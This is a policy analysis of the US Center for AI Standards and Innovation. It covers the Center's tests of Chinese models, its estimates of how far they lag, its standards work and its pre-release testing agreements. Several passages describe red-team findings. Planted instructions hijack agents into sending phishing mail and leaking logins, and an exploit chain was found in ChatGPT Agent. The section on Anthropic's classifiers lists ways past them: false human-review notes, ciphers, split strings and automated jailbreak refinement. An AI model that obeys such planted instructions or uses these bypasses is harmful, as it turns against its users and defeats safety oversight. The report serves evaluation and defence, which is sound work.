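An attacker hijacks an AI agent by hiding instructions in email or web pages that the agent then reads and follows. In earlier experiments with Claude, NIST used AgentDojo, a testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack, and gives the agent tools for each. The tester assigns an ordinary task, plants hostile instructions in the data and checks whether the agent carries them out.

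In the simulated DeepSeek tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow hostile instructions than agents running on American frontier models. A ratio like this can exaggerate a problem if the underlying rates are low.

**Harmful requests.** The Center sent the models openly malicious requests, using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A response may not be useful to a criminal, so by July 2026 the Center was also checking answers for relevant details. In biology, it still did not check whether those details were correct.

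The Center asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted how often their answers repeated inaccurate or misleading claims associated with the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models. In its December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the Center called the measure a "CCP alignment score" and defined it as the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model agrees with when asked about a subject.

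Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American business using it in English would therefore meet much less propaganda than the Chinese score suggests. The Center had expanded its set of questions since September, so the scores from the two evaluations are not directly comparable. Both sets of scores also depend on which claims somebody decided to count as party talking points.

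The Center looked for an American model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's V3.1 and compared what each cost to use. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) calls this the end-to-end cost. It is more informative than the advertised price per token (a word or piece of a word), because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it needs many more of them to reach an answer.

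One American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek on average across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* overstates this result when it refers to higher costs than "leading U.S. models", because the Center had not shown that DeepSeek cost more than GPT-5 or Opus 4.

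Downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, however. A company can download a model once, then adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted in a joint report with the House committee on competition with China.

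### What the later assessments found

The later assessments were narrower. The table summarizes the five for which the Center's own text gives detailed results. A dash means the published text has no finding on the subject.

| Model and publication date | Capability | Cost | Security and safeguards | State narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every test | A comparable US model cost 35% less | 12 times more likely to follow a hijacker; responded to 94% of jailbroken requests | Four times as many as US models |
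| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release; modest gain over V3.1 | – | – | 26% of talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About 8 months behind | Cheaper than a comparable US model on 5 of 7 tests | – | – |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2 of December 2025 | – | Resisted all public hijacking attacks; never refused to build exploits | – |
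| Kimi K3, July 2026 (cybersecurity only) | Well behind the latest US models | – | Did not refuse to attempt cyberattacks | – |

The cost result for DeepSeek V4 Pro reversed the one from 2025. CAISI (2026) compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was neither much weaker nor much more expensive per token. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the test. The Center counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out money spent on failed attempts.

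In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter that cited both the V4 Pro evaluation and a press report that the White House was reining in the Center.

GLM-5.2 was much harder to hijack than the early DeepSeek models appeared to be. The Center tried 31 publicly available attacks on each model in a trial round, then used the most effective ones in the real test. None worked on GLM-5.2. The Center also used an automated system that continually generated new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

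GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. In one test, it refused most of the 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when the Center gave it 10 tasks that involved building a working exploit, without saying that the purpose was malicious. Refusing all such tasks would hinder legitimate security researchers, who also build exploits. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail. Anyone who runs an open-weight model like GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals, so the Center treats these results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse it.

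The Kimi K3 assessment used ExploitBench, a test based on 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. A model gets points for each stage it reaches on the way to a full attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models, which the Center and the UK institute did not name, averaged 76.2%. The American models ran their own code on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

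Kimi K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the attack in one of its 10 attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself if someone first gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

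On 17 September 2026 the Center assessed GLM-5.3, the next model in Z.ai's series, and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) then reported tests done for Anthropic. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in that conclusion, but the results fit what the Center had found about GLM-5.2.

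### How far behind are Chinese models?

To estimate the gap, the Center borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals the difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. The chance rises toward 100% as ability increasingly exceeds difficulty. The Center finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of about 35 models on 15 or 16 benchmarks. It then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by 10.

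DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

The Center then plots the models by release date. It draws one trend line through the American models that set a new national record and another through the Chinese models that did the same, then measures the gap between the lines in months. For V4 Pro, the gap was about eight months. The Center also found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

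There are good reasons to trust the Center's estimate more than DeepSeek's own tests, which put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. The Center committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report. The Center's list also included two private tests, and V4 Pro did poorly on both. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5.

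The method is still limited by its assumption that one number can describe a model's ability at everything, and the choice of subjects affects the result. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched an American model released six months earlier, but in cybersecurity the gap was only four months. The mathematics tests add little information because almost every recent model scores above 90%.

The Center also left its abstract reasoning test out of the GLM-5.2 calculation. V4 Pro had scored 46% on that test and GPT-5.5 79%, so dropping it may have made Chinese models look closer to US ones. The change in the estimated gap from eight months in May to six in July is therefore weak evidence that China was catching up.

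The research group Epoch AI made its own estimate for cybersecurity in autumn 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared open-weight models with closed ones, and the leading open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | Chinese model | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
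| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| Barry, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI estimates a longer gap in cybersecurity than the Center does, although Epoch AI's estimate covers a newer Chinese model. The two organizations calculated their scores separately, so the difference between their estimates doesn't show that China fell further behind over the summer. A gap in months also depends on when American companies release their models. If a company keeps its best model private for half a year, the public gap shrinks without any progress in China.

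The House committees rejected the assumption that Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. They cited Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. That gap is hardly different from six months, but the committees made a stronger point that Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, whereas Z.ai released GLM-5.3 to everybody.

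Models behind the frontier can still cause harm. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026.

### Are the comparisons fair?

The first DeepSeek evaluation drew the most criticism. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford accuses NIST of turning open science into "a security scare". He develops open-weight models himself and says his conclusions about NIST's motives are only his opinion. His objection to the framing is easier to check, because the Center published many of its numbers.

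How well DeepSeek does depends on which American models it is compared with. Its V3.1 model trailed the American frontier, but it beat gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the evaluation, on six of the eight benchmarks in a table that the Center published in December 2025. It lost only on the two cybersecurity tests. The comparison with gpt-oss matters to a business that wants to download a model and run it privately, because it can't do that with GPT-5 or Opus 4.

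This problem persisted in late 2026. The House committees found that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative with the price and performance customers wanted.

A second problem is that the Center configured the models differently. When it tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, the American models had their developers' extra filters switched on, as they would for an ordinary customer, but GLM-5.2 had no such filters. The Center acknowledges that testing Chinese models through their developers' online services might give different results, especially on security. It replies that a company running the downloaded model would not have those filters either. This is a good answer for companies that host the model themselves, but it is less useful to people who use a Chinese company's website.

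When the Center measured hacking ability, it instead tested the American models with those filters off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. This was also sensible, because the aim was to find out the most that each model could do. But a reader who combines the two sets of results will wrongly conclude that the American models on sale had both their full hacking ability and all their safeguards.

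The language of the first press release is harder to defend. Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The Center's staff were more careful in their full report, which MeriTalk notes described the results as preliminary, acknowledged limitations in the methods and did not endorse any model. Because Lutnick is responsible for promoting American business, his statement gave readers abroad a reason to doubt the Center's measurements.

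The Center's own results are the best evidence against the charge of bias. It reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its closest American rival, that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well, and that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English. A propaganda office would probably have left out these findings. The Center's web pages on those models and on Kimi K3 also contain no triumphant quotation from Lutnick.

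### Did any test find a backdoor?

The Center has published no evidence of a backdoor in a Chinese model. Hartford emphasizes that the DeepSeek report contained no evidence of malicious code or data theft by the models. The hijacking results are sometimes easy to mistake for evidence of a backdoor, which someone has to plant on purpose. A hijacked agent obeys an outside attacker, and may do so simply because its developer trained it badly.

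The charter lists backdoors as a concern, but the Center's published accounts of Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not describe any search for hidden triggers. The tests they describe would be unlikely to find one, because a model with a backdoor could pass them all if none contained its trigger.

A tester could request the same program many times, changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's name or country, and check whether the code becomes less secure. The House Homeland Security Committee warned in November 2026 that Chinese models' behavior could differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". The committee's report has a classified annex, so the government may know more about this than it has made public.

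## What has the Center done about American standards and foreign regulation?

The last duty in the Center's charter is to resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology and to help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. The Center has done a fair amount on standards, mostly by publishing drafts and research that standards bodies and other governments can use. There is almost no public record of work on foreign regulation.

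### How an international AI standard comes about

The main committee for formal AI standards is SC 42, part of JTC 1, a joint body of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The voting members are national standards organizations with one vote each. Experts from the member countries draft a text, the members comment and vote on successive versions, and the drafters try to settle objections before publication. JTC 1 listed 25 participating countries, including China and Russia, for its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo, so the United States cannot pass a standard with its vote alone.

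A country gains influence over international standards mainly by doing the committee work. ISO/IEC JTC 1 says it proposed SC 42 in 2017 and appointed an American, Wael William Diab, as its chair. The committee's manager came from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit that represents the United States at ISO. ANSI still runs the secretariat, and ISO lists Diab as chair until the end of 2027. Americans had therefore led the committee for more than seven years when Lutnick called for American dominance.

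A company whose existing practice becomes the standard has little to change, while its rivals may have to redesign their products and repeat their tests. The advantage can grow when customers write the standard into contracts or governments write it into law. World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to do so by requiring them to base technical regulations on suitable international standards where they exist. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, advised financial institutions to help shape voluntary standards for AI agents early, before those standards influence procurement rules and supervisors. The US Chamber of Commerce (2025) wanted American standards to spread abroad for similar reasons, and quoted the AI Action Plan's aim of making American AI "the gold standard for AI worldwide".

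"Dominance" is an odd word for success in a process that depends on consensus. ANSI's rules for American standards forbid any one interest group, person or organization from dominating. ANSI (2025) defines dominance as authority or influence "by reason of superior leverage, strength, or representation" that excludes fair consideration of other views. Traditionally, no interest group, such as producers, may hold more than a third of the seats on a body that writes safety-related standards, or a majority on other bodies. ANSI requires a test for dominance only if somebody complains in writing.

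These rules cover interest groups in American bodies, not countries at ISO. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) points out that "balance" has no generally accepted definition, even in bodies with such rules. Still, if Lutnick meant dominance in ANSI's sense, he was asking for something in international bodies that the rules prohibit in American ones. He more likely meant that Americans should chair the committees and supply the drafts that everybody else ends up using.

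Much AI standards work also happens outside ISO. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists W3C and IETF, which write many of the technical standards for the web and the internet, along with the OpenID Foundation, the Linux Foundation and several others. Flanagan found less duplication between W3C and IETF than she expected. People take part in the IETF as individuals, with no national votes, which probably suits the United States because its technology companies can pay many engineers to attend.

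### Standards for AI agents

On 17 February 2026 the Center launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* said that agents could already work for hours, write code, manage email and shop. NIST worried that people would be slow to adopt agents that were unreliable or could not work with other companies' systems.

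Suppose someone tells an AI agent to book a flight. The airline needs to know whose agent it is, how much it may spend and whether it may share a passport number. If every AI company handles this differently, the airline has to build a separate connection for each. A shared protocol lets the airline build just one, and gives the company that designed the protocol a head start.

The initiative has three parts. First, NIST holds meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards so that it can write voluntary guidelines for industry to build on, and it tries to keep Americans in leading positions at international bodies. Second, the National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source projects, including protocols for agents. Third, NIST researches how an agent can prove its identity and authority. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) adds that its security tests should help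 consumers compare products.

The Center had already asked the public about agent security in January. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it warned that unchecked risks could affect "public safety", a phrase missing from the charter. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. The commenters thought ordinary cybersecurity principles still applied but needed adapting. They wanted the government to promote standards, help companies share information and explain how to put security measures in place.

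By late October, NIST's staff had published the second post in a blog series on agents' identity and authorization, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The Center had also helped write the October practices on incidents involving agents. NIST had not announced a finished standard for agents. That is normal after eight months, since formal standards often take years, but agents change much faster than that.

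### What a test score measures

Two days after launching the agent initiative, NIST announced a paper on a more basic problem. NIST had complained that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) addresses one common case by separating two quantities that testers often report as if they were the same. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger set of similar questions the testers could have asked.

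In an invented example, model A answers 80 of 100 benchmark questions correctly and model B answers 74, and each model gives the same answers every time. A's benchmark accuracy is certainly higher, because the testers have seen every answer to every question.

For generalized accuracy, the 100 questions are only a sample. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one sample to another, and it equals the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, A's standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. Its standard error is 0.4 / √100 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 72% to 88%.

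The testers compare the models on the questions where only one was right. If only A was right on 16 questions and only B was right on 10, A's six-point lead has a standard error of about five points. The 95% interval for the lead is −4 to +16, so B might still do better on a new set of questions.

Asking the same 100 questions again would not settle it, because neither model ever changes its answers. Repetition helps when a model gives different answers to the same question. If A had an 80% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, asking every question 10 times would cut its margin of error from about 8 points to 2.5.

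Real models fall between these extremes. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the paper, describes a group of models that averaged about 83% on each of two sets of tasks, one of word problems about simple tables of data and the other of questions about whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they repeated the same problem, but their success varied more from one problem to the next, which the averages don't show.

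Keller and colleagues suggest using generalized linear mixed models, a technique common in other fields but rare in AI testing. It estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty, much like the formula the Center uses to estimate China's lag. They tried it on results from 22 leading models and three public benchmarks. It often gave narrower margins of error than the usual methods, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

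It also showed that chemistry was the hardest subject for the models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models. NIST says that people and models may struggle with different questions, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

The same arithmetic applies to the government's own tests. AISI's 2024 hacking test had 40 challenges, so a score of 35% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way as an estimate of how a model would do on hacking challenges in general. The method does not favor American models, and any statistician can check it.

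### Monitoring AI after release

Even a statistically sound test happens before customers start using a system in ways nobody planned. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) covers what companies should watch for once a system is in use. It draws on 87 publications and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, when the office was still AISI.

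Rao and colleagues sorted the work into six kinds of monitoring:

| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | An unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Noticing gradual changes in performance |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Keeping records across many computers |
| Human factors | Whether people get clear, high-quality results | Studying how people and AI influence each other |
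| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse it | Detecting deceptive behavior |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and standards | Keeping track of complicated policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it promotes "human flourishing" | Measuring benefits to people |

Workshop participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against. One did not know where to report a model's bad behavior, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Monitoring can also conflict with privacy, because a detailed record of an agent's actions may reveal its user. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that ISO standards and the European Union's AI Act define "AI systems" differently, so a company that follows the standards may still be unsure whether the law covers its product.

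The paper documents these problems and leaves the solutions to later work. Four of its eight authors had left NIST by the time it came out. Its outside reviewers came from the UK institute, the Partnership on AI and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The Center was therefore still consulting allies and civil society, although its charter mentioned neither.

### The international network

AISI hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The network's members came from nine countries and the European Union. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said in its mission statement that it wanted to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

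The June 2025 charter made its future look doubtful. Oduro (2025) of Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, wrote in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that the Center seemed interested in "capture" instead of collaboration, and that other countries would have to do what America said.

The network continued, and the Center hosted its next technical meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and does not mention an American request. But the American and British institutes had both dropped "safety"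 from their names by then, so the old name no longer fit two of the leading members.

The British and American governments explained the network's purpose differently. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, talked about making trust "the foundation of progress". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists reflecting "American values" and countering "authoritarian influence" among the aims of American participation. NIST also promised that the Center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and promised to promote "gold-standard measurement science".

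The network's publications since then have been about measurement. In February 2026 the members announced eight areas of agreement and five open questions, which UK AISI published as *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for instance, that testers should decide what they are measuring before they start, report their uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They also agreed that testers should consider different languages, since safeguards may work differently in each. They had not settled how much testers can publish without helping people misuse a model.

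The first full guidance followed in July, when the network (NAAIMES) met in Seoul. *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026) covers automated tests of language models and is meant for independent evaluators. It builds most notably on NIST AI 800-2, the Center's draft on automated benchmarks, and repeatedly refers readers to that draft for more detail. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources has since shared the guidance with Australian readers in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*.

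This is the clearest case of the Center influencing international practice, and it happened because the Center had a useful draft ready early. However, the guidance is narrow. It does not cover tests of agents, safeguards or human uplift, or explain how to interpret results. The members plan to address agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

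The Americans were less prominent in the essays that accompanied the guidance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's innovation department (ISED), lists the EU, France and Singapore as the other contributors to the series.

In a footnote, NAAIMES points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The Center's advice on benchmarks could therefore help companies comply with European rules, although Lutnick told the Center to guard against those rules.

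### Has the Center opposed any foreign rules?

The Center kept its duty to resist foreign regulation after the second renaming, and NIST's website still lists that duty. The obvious target is the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems sold in Europe and sets requirements for developers of general-purpose models. The Center has no known public position on the law. None of 20 items on NIST's AI news page, dating from about February to November 2026, is about a foreign regulation. The Center may have done more than it has announced, such as privately advising trade negotiators.

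Other parts of the government have more experience with this work. The US Trade Representative negotiates trade agreements and publishes a yearly list of foreign trade barriers, and the State Department handles diplomacy. In 2022, the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration asked for comments on foreign AI policies. Omaar (2022) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, replied with a survey that sorted governments into "light-touch" and "heavy-handed" regulators. Vice President Vance, speaking for the White House, rejected "onerous international rules" in his 2025 Paris speech.

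A small testing office adds little to this by lobbying, but it could add technical evidence, for example by showing that a test required by a foreign regulator does not measure the intended danger. European officials might even welcome that evidence if they trusted the office.

### Can an advocate be a trusted tester?

The Center's charter tells it both to measure American models and to defend American companies against foreign rules. Having both jobs makes it harder for the Center to convince people who would prefer different test results, the people it most needs to convince. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the Center to another department, such as Energy or State, out of a related worry that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety.

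The usual reply is that NIST has long served American interests while measuring things honestly. In an earlier draft plan for AI measurement, NIST promised to contribute to voluntary consensus standards for evaluating AI. Americans ran SC 42 under both Trump and Biden before the renaming. Even Oduro, a strong critic of the Center, writes that it would be naive to think AISI was not also meant to help the United States "flex its dominance".

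This is a good reply in the case of standards. Everyone on an international committee knows which country each delegate represents, and the other members can read an American draft and vote against it, so a biased proposal can do only limited damage. The same goes for the "zero drafts" of standards that NIST's AI consortium prepares.

The network's use of the Center's draft shows that other governments respect its methods, but they could read that draft for themselves. When the Center lobbies a foreign regulator, it could be relying on unpublished tests that the regulator can't check. Other governments have less reason to trust the Center's claims in that case, because it has instructions to oppose their regulations.

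The Center's apparent inactivity on foreign rules has therefore probably helped its reputation. A commerce secretary who wanted to protect that reputation could remove the Center's duty to work on foreign rules and leave that work to the trade officials who already do it.

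## Does the Center still test American frontier models before release?

As of May 2026, the Center still tested American frontier models before release. By then it had agreements with five leading American developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. A month later, President Trump gave the most urgent part of this work, testing whether new models are dangerously good at hacking, to the Treasury and two security agencies. The Center kept its agreements but has since said little publicly about what it tests before release.

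### The agreements

Both of AISI's original agreements survived the renaming. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the Center on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company had recently widened the partnership, which had covered its models' abilities, to include the security of its products.

On 5 May 2026 the Center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. xAI had already agreed to work with AISI in early 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the Center had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk identifies these partnerships as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST did not say which terms had changed.

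The agreements let the Center evaluate models before and after release and do research with the developers. Developers often give the Center versions of models with some or all of the safeguards removed, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Experts from other agencies can join the tests. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, while the June 2025 charter mentions only unclassified evaluations.

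NIST's figure of 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because it combines tests done before and after release. If the count starts with AISI's first tests in autumn 2024, the average is about two a month. That is fast for such a small office, but an "evaluation" could be anything from a long study to a quick check of one ability. AISI published detailed results for two American models in 2024. Since then, the Center's public assessments have included American models mainly for comparison with Chinese ones.

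Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May announcement a "sharp change" from the White House's policy of fast innovation without guardrails. The change was smaller for the Center, which had been testing models under voluntary agreements all along. The main difference was that three more large developers had joined.

### What the 2025 tests found

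The Center's best-documented discovery was in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. The Center used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computers the agent could reach in a session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

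At first the Center's staff thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections in OpenAI's design. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the full attack worked about half the time. The staff used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day.

This work was useful, but the product was apparently already in customers' hands when the Center found the flaws, so it was not a success for pre-deployment testing. The Center was looking for a way to break into a product, which required people who understood both ordinary software security and AI. That had little to do with AISI's earlier tests of Claude and o1, which were meant to measure how much a model could do.

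Anthropic's account gives clearer evidence of testing before release. The company uses classifiers, automated filters that look for attempts to get dangerous help from its models. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that the Center and the UK institute tested several versions of these filters before the company deployed models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, two months after the renaming.

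The testers found several ways past the filters:

- Adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the request got past some early versions completely.
- Ciphers and swapped characters disguised harmful requests.
- Breaking a harmful string into innocent-looking pieces, scattered through a longer text, also worked.
- An automated system took a weak jailbreak and improved it, step by step, into one that worked on many kinds of request.

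One other jailbreak was serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that particular trick.

Government testers had far more help than a criminal would. Anthropic gave them versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. They could also see how the filters scored each attempt, and they had internal documents about known weaknesses. An outsider might not have found the same jailbreaks, but the company can fix them before anyone does.

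Anthropic credits most of these findings to both governments together, so the Center's own contribution is impossible to determine. OpenAI distinguished their roles more clearly, saying that the Center worked on agents while the UK institute attacked the safeguards against biological misuse and submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

Both accounts come from companies that wanted to be seen cooperating with governments. Neither company mentioned delaying a release because of a test or leaving a serious weakness in place. Still, they described specific and sometimes embarrassing failures, which makes their accounts more credible than general praise would have been.

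### How Mythos Preview led to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable to release publicly, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model could find highly complex software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them, and that Anthropic said it had found thousands.

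Anthropic had decided by itself who could use the model. This was probably better than releasing it publicly, but it left the government without an established way to learn about such a model early or influence who got it. The Center's agreements gave it access for testing but no role in choosing customers.

A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of reported debate inside the administration, with one side worried that advanced models would dramatically accelerate cyber threats. Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May. According to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), he postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. He signed a reduced version on 2 June. Its focus on hacking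 and on early access for "trusted partners" closely fits the problem that Mythos Preview had raised, though the order does not name the model.

### How the order works

White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary scheme with four main steps.

1. The government develops a classified benchmark for measuring how good models are at hacking, and sets a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
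2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose the partners who will get early access, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

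In the third step, the government could have a model for up to 30 days before it goes to trusted partners, who would themselves normally have it before the public. Mitchell describes this as a 30-day review before release, which is an easy misreading. If a developer wanted to let power companies use a model on 1 October and everybody else use it on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public launch. The developer could also offer the government only a week with the model before the power companies get it.

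The developer could also offer nothing. Trump's order bars interpreting this part of it as authorizing a mandatory license or permit for new models. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), Skadden nevertheless advised developers to consider the possible 30 days when planning releases, and thought the voluntary scheme could become the basis for more substantial oversight.

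A public test of hacking ability could teach attackers something, and developers could train their models to do well on it. Keeping the benchmark classified reduces both risks. However, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the classified process may limit transparency and gives the government some freedom to widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. It also means that developers cannot tell from public documents whether their models are covered.

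### Who is in charge

The Center does not appear in the order. Its parent agency does, but in a minor role.

| Task | Who leads | Role for the Commerce Department and NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Consulted, through NIST's director |
| Decide whether a model is covered | Director of the NSA | None named |
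| Design the voluntary scheme | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted, through NIST's director |
| Run a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities | Treasury | None named |

Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) lists NIST among the bodies that would establish the classified process, but the order's text gives NIST a smaller role than that suggests. The order does allow other agencies to help "as appropriate", so the NSA could ask the Center's staff to build or run some of the tests.

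The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* cites reports that some officials wanted traditional national security agencies to take over the security side of AI policy. There is a reasonable case for this, since the NSA employs far more hacking experts than CAISI could afford and can build tests from vulnerabilities that are still secret. AISI borrowed some of the NSA's experts to test o1 in 2024.

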